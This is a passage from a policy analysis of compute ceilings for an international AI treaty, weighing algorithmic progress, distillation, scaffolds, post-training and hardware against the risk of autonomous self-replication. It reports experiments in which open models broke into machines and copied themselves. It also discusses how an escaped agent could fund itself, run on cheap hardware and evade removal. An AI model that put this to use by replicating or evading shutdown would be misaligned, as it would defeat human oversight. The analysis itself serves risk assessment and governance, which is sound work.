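A fixed compute ceiling weakens as algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run two years from now could match the capability of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run today. But estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely.

Several recent publications give a rate close to threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. MIRI also used threefold when it chose its ceiling, though it noted that more recent data pointed to a much faster trend. These figures agree largely because they come from the same source, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so they should not count as three independent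 confirmations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a more direct method, which was to find models that matched an earlier model's abilities with less training compute and calculate the saving per year. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers had few cases and consider the method quite unreliable. It can give absurd results when two models are released close together. If the second came out a month after the first and needed a fifth of the compute, the annual rate would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

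The two Qwen models with nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index show how sensitive such estimates are to the assumed number of training tokens. The older model, released in July 2025, has 22 billion active parameters, and the newer one, released seven months later, has 3 billion. If Alibaba trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer model reached nearly the same score with about a seventh of the compute, equivalent to a 30-fold reduction a year. If it used twice as many tokens for the newer model, the rate falls to about ninefold. The newer model may also have learned from a larger one, in which case part of the apparent saving would come from leaving out the larger model's compute.

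The table shows each rate extended over two years. It also gives an estimate of how long until a developer could match Qwen3.6-27B using at most 10^24 FLOP of training compute, assuming Qwen3.6-27B took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 60-fold rate is the MIRI team's estimate for developers catching up with the frontier.

| Reduction in compute needed per year | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Time until a legal model could match Qwen3.6-27B |
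|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.6 years |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| Tenfold | 10^26 | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 5 months |

Two years of progress at the highest rate would take a ceiling of 10^24 well past the compute of Grok 4, so the assumed rate matters more than most other uncertainties about the ceiling. If a drafter allowed for threefold progress a year and it turned out to be tenfold, the ceiling would be about 11 times too high after two years.

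Algorithmic progress may not have a single annual rate. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later found a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year. It attributed 72% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer that current language models use. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text for the same amount of compute.

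The gains also depended on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, progress over the same ten years may have been only 20-fold. Some improvements are fully effective only in large runs, so a low ceiling might limit the benefit of future ideas as well as compute. But this offers little reassurance at 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred million times the scale where progress was slow.

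The estimates based on Ho and colleagues' study also miss some of the progress made since. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. Rising compute also contributes to the best scores, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone. But replication is a long practical task, and reinforcement learning on long tasks may improve a model's ability to replicate faster than it reduces the model's average prediction error.

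MIRI proposes restricting research into new training methods. Inspectors could keep a list of the methods that existed before the agreement and reject any monitored run that used a newer one. MIRI thinks scaling laws might allow solid predictions if progress in algorithms and data really stopped. A training-compute figure would then be a much better guide to a model's abilities than it is now, but only after the treaty had been in force for some time, and drafters have to choose the first figure while methods are still changing.

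Without research restrictions, states would have to keep lowering the ceiling, which would make it harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress each year, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability to about a fifteenth in two years. Inspectors would need to watch more and smaller clusters to detect the same kind of model.

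Applied to self-copying, the limit of C / (a × k) comes out very low. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggests that C, the least compute that might be enough, is at most about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With 9 for *a* and the invented value of 5 for *k*, as before, the ceiling would be

6.5 × 10^23 / (9 × 5) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

*UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about one billion parameters, took 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, almost four times this limit. Few people would regard that model as dangerous. A ceiling strict enough to rule out self-copying would therefore ban a large share of ordinary small language models. Setting a ceiling for ARA would require a value of C that nobody has measured.

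### Counting the compute of a teacher model

Developers often build small models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. The student may train on solutions the teacher wrote. It may also train on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which provide much more information than a single correct answer. The student can then reach a level of ability that would take far more compute to reach by training on ordinary text.

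The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls this method "Strong-to-Weak Distillation" and describes it as a way to build the smaller Qwen3 models with much less compute. Alibaba may well have used it for later generations. If so, the 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP estimated for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out some of the compute that made the model capable, and a developer without a large teacher model might need more compute to achieve the same result.

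A treaty could count the compute of a distilled model in three ways. It could include only the student's training, add the compute the teacher used to produce the training material, or also add what it took to train the teacher. For a student with N(S) active parameters, a teacher with N(T) and D tokens of material, the first two counts are

student's training = 6 × N(S) × D

student's training and teacher's output = 6 × N(S) × D + 2 × N(T) × D

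Generating the text takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. If Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, generates one trillion tokens for a student with 3 billion, training the student takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and generating the text takes 2.1 × 10^23, nearly 12 times as much. The total is still less than a quarter of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling.

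EU law would count the compute a teacher model uses to generate synthetic training data toward the student model's total, but the MIRI draft's definition of training could easily leave it out. Inspectors might also miss this work, since a teacher generating training data looks much like any other model answering questions.

*Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small mathematics model, points out that the computing resources needed to run a teacher model are easy to overlook. They are especially large in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and the teacher assesses them during training. The developer needs the teacher's weights and has to keep the teacher running throughout. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, this takes at least one additional server of about eight advanced chips. Open-weight models make good teachers because their weights are available, and those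 that existed before the MIRI draft took effect would stay legal under it.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would close the loophole, but it would create worse problems. Any student of a model above the ceiling would be illegal, even if it had learned from only a few hundred examples. The web also contains a lot of text written by large models, so a developer could break the rule unknowingly. A teacher's compute is also a poor guide to how much the student gains. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that students can benefit from teachers weaker than themselves. In one experiment with 300 billion training tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion.

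Limite 1B, a mathematics model released in late 2026, shows how misleading a low training-compute figure can be. Prignano and colleagues put its training compute at 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the proposed ceiling. It scored 94% on AIME 2026, a difficult US school mathematics competition, about the same as models trained with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute. The figure includes pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning, but excludes reinforcement learning and the compute used for any teacher model.

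Limite's main teacher, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote 5.5 million solutions containing about 26 billion tokens. Producing them took at least 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which would add only about 9% to the compute listed for Limite. The listed figure also omits the compute used to train the models Limite learned from, which is much larger. At one stage, Limite learned to prefer the answers of Qwen3-32B, which took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train if Alibaba used its usual 36 trillion tokens. That is nearly seven times the ceiling and 4,000 times the compute listed for Limite.

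Limite is no threat as a replicator. When someone asked it to explain photosynthesis, it began to describe dividing cells. Its developers gave up almost everything except mathematics to reach such a score with so little compute, and an agent that has to find customers, manage servers and recover from setbacks would need much broader skills. But administering servers and installing software are also fairly narrow skills, and a computer can check the results automatically, as it can in mathematics. A developer could try to build a small specialist in self-copying in the same way, using a legal older model as its teacher.

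Inspectors who examined the training data of a monitored run might notice material that teaches a model to copy itself. But a run the size of Limite's is well below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins under the MIRI draft.

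## Whether scaffolding and post-training carry capped models over the line

A training-compute ceiling limits the compute used to train a model, but people can keep improving the model afterward. They can give it a better scaffold, fine-tune it on good examples, train it with reinforcement learning, or let it run for longer on each task. If these methods together improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a model trained at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP may end up as capable as one trained with 10^25. Drafters therefore need a rough estimate of how much each method adds and what it costs.

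### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers used to measure such improvements separately, on tests that nobody could easily compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They took a model trained with compute C, noted its score with the improvement, and estimated the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is then

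compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 40% on a test, or 55% if it can use a web browser. If a model without a browser would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP to score 55%, the browser has a gain of 5.

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute needed to produce each answer varied much more. Some methods added none, while others multiplied it by a hundred or more.

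| Method | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and picking one with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
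| A scaffold that searches among possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |

A gain applies only to the test used to measure it. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on that task and none on many other language tests. Nobody has published a gain for replication, and drafters can't substitute one measured in mathematics.

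Model size matters too, as it does for algorithmic progress. Davidson and colleagues noticed that many methods work only once a model is large enough.

The 2023 figures also describe models that had received little post-training by current standards. Developers now build many of these improvements in before release, so adding them afterwards would not produce the same gain again. In an experiment by METR (2024), for example, OpenAI's own post-training raised a simple GPT-4 agent's success rate on 195 tasks from 5% to 30%, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had a trained checker choose among eight possible actions at every step. The rate rose to 38%, but this increase could have been due to chance.

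METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much capability to a model already competently trained as an agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, whereas people who have a model's weights can fine-tune it without that restriction. METR also expected others to find substantial room for improvement.

### What a scaffold can add

A scaffold determines what input, tools and error feedback the model gets, and when it may stop. Changing the scaffold takes programmers' time and sometimes more spending on tokens, but no training compute.

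Small models seem to benefit most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a new scaffold designed for models small enough to run on a laptop. Across four open models, it scored 0.886 out of 1 on tasks such as producing a working file, while three other open scaffolds scored between 0.405 and 0.631. With the smallest model, at about two billion parameters, the comparison was 0.821 to 0.271.

The other scaffolds usually failed because the agent stopped too early. In 53 of their 54 runs with the smallest model, it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and work, and doesn't let the model declare the task finished until they do. When Wang and Huang switched off five of its six completion checks, the score fell by 0.152. Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference.

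Wang and Huang tested their own product, so the comparison with rival scaffolds needs independent confirmation. The test with the checks switched off is more convincing because it compares Mingbird with itself, on tasks that weren't used to design it.

There is also a theoretical reason why small models would depend on scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to do alone what a model and scaffold can do together. Models trained this way never caught up when they were the same size as the scaffolded model. The gap narrowed or closed when they were larger, reasoned for longer or had simpler scaffolds to imitate. A scaffold can therefore restore some of the capability that a model loses under a training-compute ceiling.

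The choice among good scaffolds matters less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that success at repairing software ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. More complicated scaffolds were not reliably better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of at most eight percentage points between scaffolds.

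*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a much larger gap on a coding test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of problems in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general one. This mostly shows how much a badly suited scaffold can lower a model's score, and doesn't prove that scaffolds can double a model's ability.

 

The best scaffold also changes with the model and the task, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) shows across 66 combinations. An inspector who tests a model in only one scaffold could therefore badly underestimate its capabilities.

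Developers' own scaffolds are not necessarily the best choice for long unattended work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour when METR ran it in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR's later *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a very simple loop, and that GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's scaffold. Companies design these products for users who check on the work, and GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

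Scaffolds make a bigger difference to cost than to performance. Vats and Golev found that the number of tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold with the scaffold. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly reports that scaffolds had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time in investment banking tasks. An escaped agent has to pay for its tokens. A job that sells for $5 and costs $0.50 in computing with an efficient scaffold could cost $20 with a wasteful one. A better scaffold could therefore make an agent self-supporting without making it more skilful.

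### Lost between two agents

The Palisade experiment is the closest evidence on replication. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds, did not tune them for any open-weight model, and did not fine-tune any models. Many runs with open-weight models ended at the handoff to the second agent, which was meant to do the copying.

| Runs without a refusal | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
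|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 31 | 47 | 48 |
| Gained full control of the target | 25 | 30 | 28 |
| Started the second agent | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Produced a working copy | 4 | 9 | 16 |

Suppose a better scaffold had started the second agent after every successful break-in, and these extra agents had done as well as the others. The expected number of working copies would then be

- Qwen3.6-35B: 25 × 4/10 = 10, or 32% of runs instead of 13%;
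- Qwen3.5-122B: 30 × 9/15 = 18, or 38% instead of 19%;
- Qwen3.6-27B: 28 × 16/27 ≈ 17, or 35% instead of 33%.

If the handoff were repaired, the three models would be about equally good at copying themselves. If Alibaba trained them on the same number of tokens, the 27B model took nine times as much compute as the 35B model, which has far fewer active parameters and was probably under the 10^24 ceiling. On this one test, the repair would then help about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

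That estimate is probably somewhat high. An agent that forgets to start its partner may be confused in other ways, and the figure for the 35B model is based on only ten second agents. The 27B model also managed the handoff almost every time in the same scaffold, so the failure is partly due to the weaker model, though a good scaffold can compensate for that. Air and colleagues add that, rather than a lack of ability, most later failures came from running out of working memory or from file transfers timing out, and software can help with both of those problems.

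They also cite a claim by AISLE, a security company, that small open models in well-engineered scaffolds match frontier models on some hacking tasks. This is the company's own claim, but it supports the same conclusion as the handoff figures.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can take little compute and still improve a model a good deal. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged.

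Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 (range 1 to 100) for early reasoning models. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute.

Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Because the gains multiply, each contributes a factor of about three (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). The estimate depends on guesses about which models share a base model, and it comes mainly from mathematics and science tests, where reasoning helps most. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined.

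Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased its use of reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis concluding that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

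The returns eventually run out, at least for a given model and method. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the success rate R changes with the compute C used for reinforcement learning, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R(0) + (A − R(0)) / (1 + (C(mid)/C)^B)

R(0) is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C(mid) is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C(mid) gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%. Curves fitted early in a run predicted the rest of it well.

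Larger models approached higher performance ceilings, which supports the case for a compute limit because it suggests that reinforcement learning cannot fully replace a bigger base model. But better methods also raised the ceiling. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in a single layer of the network raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A compute limit does not stop people from discovering such improvements.

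*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that reinforcement learning consistently raised the chance that small chess models would solve a puzzle on the first try. It did less to raise their chance of solving it at least once in sixteen tries, and additional pre-training often helped more there. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

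If the same holds for agents, replication would become easier, because it depends on completing a long chain of steps reliably, and some mistakes allow no second try. Inspectors should then count a model as capable of any part of ARA that it completes even once in many attempts, because further training could make it succeed regularly.

### Running for longer

An agent that runs for longer can reconsider its plan, check its work and try again. This needs no extra training, but each additional token costs money.

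METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. For Opus 4.5, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that larger budgets help more in hacking. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In a later analysis, AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and that the latest models were still improving beyond 100 million.

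Both results may be right, since the tasks and the models differ. Persistence helps in hacking because an intruder who fails a hundred times needs to succeed only once, provided nobody notices the failures. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread in much this way. Longer runs therefore probably help an agent more with breaking into machines than with running a business.

The cost of longer runs is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as many tokens, and also found that the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, a 25-fold increase in tokens would cost no more than before after

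ln(25) / ln(73) ≈ 0.75 years.

However, much of the fall in cost comes from smaller and better-trained models, and a treaty that also restricted research would slow their development. Hardware alone improves far more slowly. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, the same saving takes about twelve years. A ceiling could therefore make longer runs more expensive for an escaped agent than current trends suggest.

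### What 10^23 FLOP of post-training allows

MIRI's draft would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. To see how much reinforcement learning that permits, take a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active. Assume ten operations per parameter for each token, as in the earlier estimate for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Leave out the additional cost of very long inputs and of any programs the agent runs. The developer can then use

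10^23 / (10 × 30 × 10^9) ≈ 330 billion tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Kind of task | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | A hard mathematics problem | 17 million |
| 1 million | A long programming task | 330,000 |
| 5 million | The point where METR's gains flattened | 67,000 |

A sparse model with 3 billion active parameters could make ten times as many attempts as the 30-billion-parameter model. Plain fine-tuning needs about six operations per parameter for each token, so the 30-billion-parameter model could learn from about 560 billion tokens of examples. In Davidson and colleagues' table, the small model that learned from a larger one used only about 24 billion tokens.

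The limit is also close to the compute used in reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the first open reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that this training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% as much as the model's pre-training. If pre-training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10^23. Chips tend to sit idle more often during reinforcement learning, so the true figure was probably lower, and the run might well have been legal.

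A limit of 10^23 FLOP would have some value because it would stop the very large reinforcement learning runs that companies now carry out. But it would still allow hundreds of thousands of long practice tasks, which could be plenty for teaching narrow skills like installing software. Using the whole allowance on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips would take at least ten weeks.

### Skills that are harder to add

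Scaffolds can fix forgetfulness, poor handoffs and premature claims of success, but it is much less clear whether they can supply the judgement an agent needs when people are trying to stop it.

In METR's tests with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once wrote a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, it wasted most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the answers. An agent that managed its only bank account this carelessly would soon run out of money. A programmer can add checks only for mistakes they have thought of, and an investigator will look for the others.

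More recent models still have trouble with judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

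An agent learning to survive opposition may not find out for weeks that a payment has aroused suspicion, and by then it may have no chance to use the lesson. Still, researchers can turn simple forms of opposition into a scored exercise. In one of METR's 2024 tasks, an agent had to keep a program working while another program tried to shut it down. It is unknown whether this kind of practice would prepare a model for human investigators.

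On present evidence, better scaffolds and modest post-training could well enable a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to copy itself to poorly defended machines. At least one such model can probably do this already. Better scaffolds and post-training might also help an agent cover its costs. There is much weaker evidence that they would help it survive a determined effort to remove it.

### How large a margin the ceiling needs

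Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should begin at a lower level of capability than the one known to be dangerous. In the formula for the ceiling,

ceiling ≤ C / (a × k),

that buffer is *k*, for which the calculations so far have used an invented value of 5. MIRI lists gains from post-training and inference among the weaknesses of compute thresholds but does not put a number on them. An early attempt to predict them, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, admits to a lot of guesswork.

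Multiplying all the measured gains together would exaggerate the margin because it would count some of them twice. Epoch AI's factor of 10 already includes longer thinking. Scaffold gains may also come partly from extra inference. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that made the agent stop and report its difficulties used more tokens than the baseline in every comparison.

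The right value of *k* also depends on how testers estimate C, the smallest amount of training compute that might produce an ARA-capable model. If they use models with thorough post-training, several good scaffolds and very large token budgets, *k* has to cover only improvements people invent later, and a factor of 3 might be enough. If they use general-purpose scaffolds and no fine-tuning, as Air and colleagues did, *k* must also cover everything the testers left out.

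A factor of 10 seems a sensible minimum, since it matches Epoch AI's central estimate and is close to the ninefold effect of repairing the handoff. Cautious drafters might prefer 30, the top of the range that the Institute for Law & AI's article cites for post-training. For *a* = 9, the table gives the smallest C at which a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would still be low enough.

| Margin (*k*) | When it might be appropriate | Smallest safe value of C (FLOP) |
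|---|---|---|
| 3 | Testers have already drawn out nearly all of a model's ability | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Central estimate for reasoning models | 9 × 10^25 |
| 30 | Top of the range for post-training | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 100 | Top of Epoch AI's range | 9 × 10^26 |

With the largest margin, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be safe only if ARA required more training compute than Grok 4 used. For self-copying alone, a margin of 10 would lower the ceiling to about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring would start under MIRI's draft.

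If governments spent more on testing existing models, they could therefore justify a smaller margin and a higher ceiling, which would ban fewer useful models. But none of these factors comes from tests of whether models can earn money or evade removal, so even the factor of 10 is a judgement.

### Why inspectors cannot police the improvements instead

Governments could do without the margin if they could stop people from improving finished models, but that would be much harder than limiting training. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, while the Mingbird scaffold is about 12,000 lines of Python that anyone can download. Writing a scaffold leaves no trace in a data centre's records. The features that would help an escaped agent also help an AI assistant finish an accountant's spreadsheet, so a ban would have to cover much of the ordinary software industry.

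Fine-tuning uses very few chips. Fine-tuning a model trained at the ceiling, using 1% as much compute as the original training, takes 10^22 FLOP, exactly where monitoring would begin. At 0.01%, it takes 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. Inspectors would have to watch individual chips to catch runs that small.

Longer running time is even harder to control, because a server does the same work whether it generates extra tokens for an escaped agent or for a paying customer. Governments could at least retest the most widely used open-weight models whenever scaffolds improved, but they would learn that an old model had become dangerous only after its weights had been copied to thousands of disks.

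## What hardware copies of a capped model need

To run a copy of a model, an agent needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory, and larger models need more chips. A training-compute ceiling therefore hinders replication by making new models less capable, but it also makes each copy smaller and cheaper to run. If the saving mattered more than the lost capability, a very low ceiling could make replication a worse problem.

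### The size of a capped model

A developer can spend a fixed amount of training compute on a larger model or on more training text. The standard example of a good balance is Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022. Epoch AI lists it with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters and 20 × N training tokens, the usual formula becomes

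training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

At 10^24 FLOP, N is about 91 billion. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights take up 183 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to 46 GB. CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's top gaming card, describes the loss of quality as small. Even a small loss could matter for an agent that must complete a long chain of steps. If rounding lowered its success rate per step from 95% to 94%, its chance of finishing 20 steps would fall from 36% to 29%.

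For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4 used, the same formula gives 2 trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 4 bits each. Model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a ceiling 100 times lower makes the model only 10 times smaller.

### Training smaller models for longer

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives roughly the best model for the training compute, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users pays for training once and for inference with every reply, so it often does better to train a smaller model on more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent models in 2025 used 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, has less than half as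 many parameters as Chinchilla but took almost five times as much compute to train.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two further reasons. Training a very big model would tie up a company's chips for months, and most companies would have to split the run between data centres, which is less efficient. For a while, post-training offered similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

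At 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times Chinchilla's ratio, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows

N = √(10^24 / (6 × 400)) ≈ 20 billion parameters,

or about 10 GB at 4 bits. The smaller model is somewhat less capable. *On AI Scaling* gives a rule of thumb that training on m times the best amount of data per parameter costs as much performance as cutting training compute by a factor of m^(1/3). For m = 20, the factor is 2.7. The 20-billion-parameter model would therefore perform like one with 55 billion parameters, trained at Chinchilla's ratio with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

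Under a strict ceiling, training compute would be scarce, and a developer who wants the best legal model would have good reason not to give up a factor of 2.7 in compute. Some developers would probably return to larger models, whose copies would be harder to host than those of today's small models.

### Sparse models

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token, but the computer has to keep all the experts in memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

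DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and takes up 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A dense model trained with the same compute at Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters would have about 168 billion parameters and take up 84 GB at the same precision. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs about four times as much memory as the dense model but less than a quarter of the arithmetic for each token.

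*On AI Scaling* suggests that a model with only 3% of its parameters active would do best with about 220 training tokens per active parameter. At 10^24 FLOP, this gives 27 billion active parameters and about 920 billion in total. Such a model is realistic, since Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and Moonshot could have kept it under the ceiling by training it on a third as much text.

The table compares these designs. The last column assumes data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each and leaves some memory free for the text the model is processing.

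| Training compute (FLOP) | Design | Total parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Dense, 400 tokens per parameter | 20 billion | 41 GB | 10 GB | A 16 GB gaming card |
| 10^24 | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 91 billion | 183 GB | 46 GB | One chip |
| 10^24 | Sparse, 3% active | 920 billion | 1.8 TB | 460 GB | Eight chips |
| 10^26 | Dense, 400 tokens per parameter | 204 billion | 408 GB | 102 GB | Two chips |
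| 10^26 | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 913 billion | 1.8 TB | 456 GB | Eight chips |
| 10^26 | Sparse, 3% active | 9.2 trillion | 18 TB | 4.6 TB | 64 chips |
| 5 × 10^26 | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 2 trillion | 4.1 TB | 1 TB | 16 chips |

A sparse model trained at the lower ceiling can take up as much memory as a dense model trained with 100 times the compute, so a training-compute ceiling does not reliably keep copies small. It does limit how much arithmetic they need.

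### What the tested models needed

In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. Running continuously for a month, the smaller model would cost about $730 to $1,460 and the larger one $3,650 to $5,840.

The larger model's weights came to about 119 GB, roughly one byte per parameter. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in 16 minutes, only part of the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication took.

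Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that copied itself and was probably under the 10^24 ceiling, also ran on one A100. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 18 GB and fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Air and colleagues think such models put self-replication within reach of consumer hardware, but they ran their tests on data-centre chips. Rounding the weights to 4 bits might also make the model copy itself less reliably.

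Fine-tuning a model takes three to four times as much memory as running it, according to CodeSOTA, so an agent would need more hardware to retrain itself. For Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, that means 162 to 216 GB, or at least three A100s. Copies on gaming cards could therefore change their scaffolds and stored instructions quite easily, but changing their weights would be harder.

Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have GPUs that could run these models, so an agent that breaks into machines would also find few it could use.

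### A model spread over 20 servers

A very large model would need far more hardware. In the online debate over Segerie's post, one researcher estimated the hardware needed to run a 10-terabyte model, with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each and a quarter of them active. Training it at Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, counting only the active ones, would take about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 4 took.

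The researcher divided the model among 20 servers with eight H100s each. Each server would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. These results take up about 32 kilobytes per token, so a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The researcher halved this to 15,000 to be realistic. At that speed each server would perform 3.75 × 10^15 operations a second, only about 20–25% of what its chips could do, so the connections between servers would be the bottleneck. The researcher thought the arrangement would probably work, but didn't consider this obvious.

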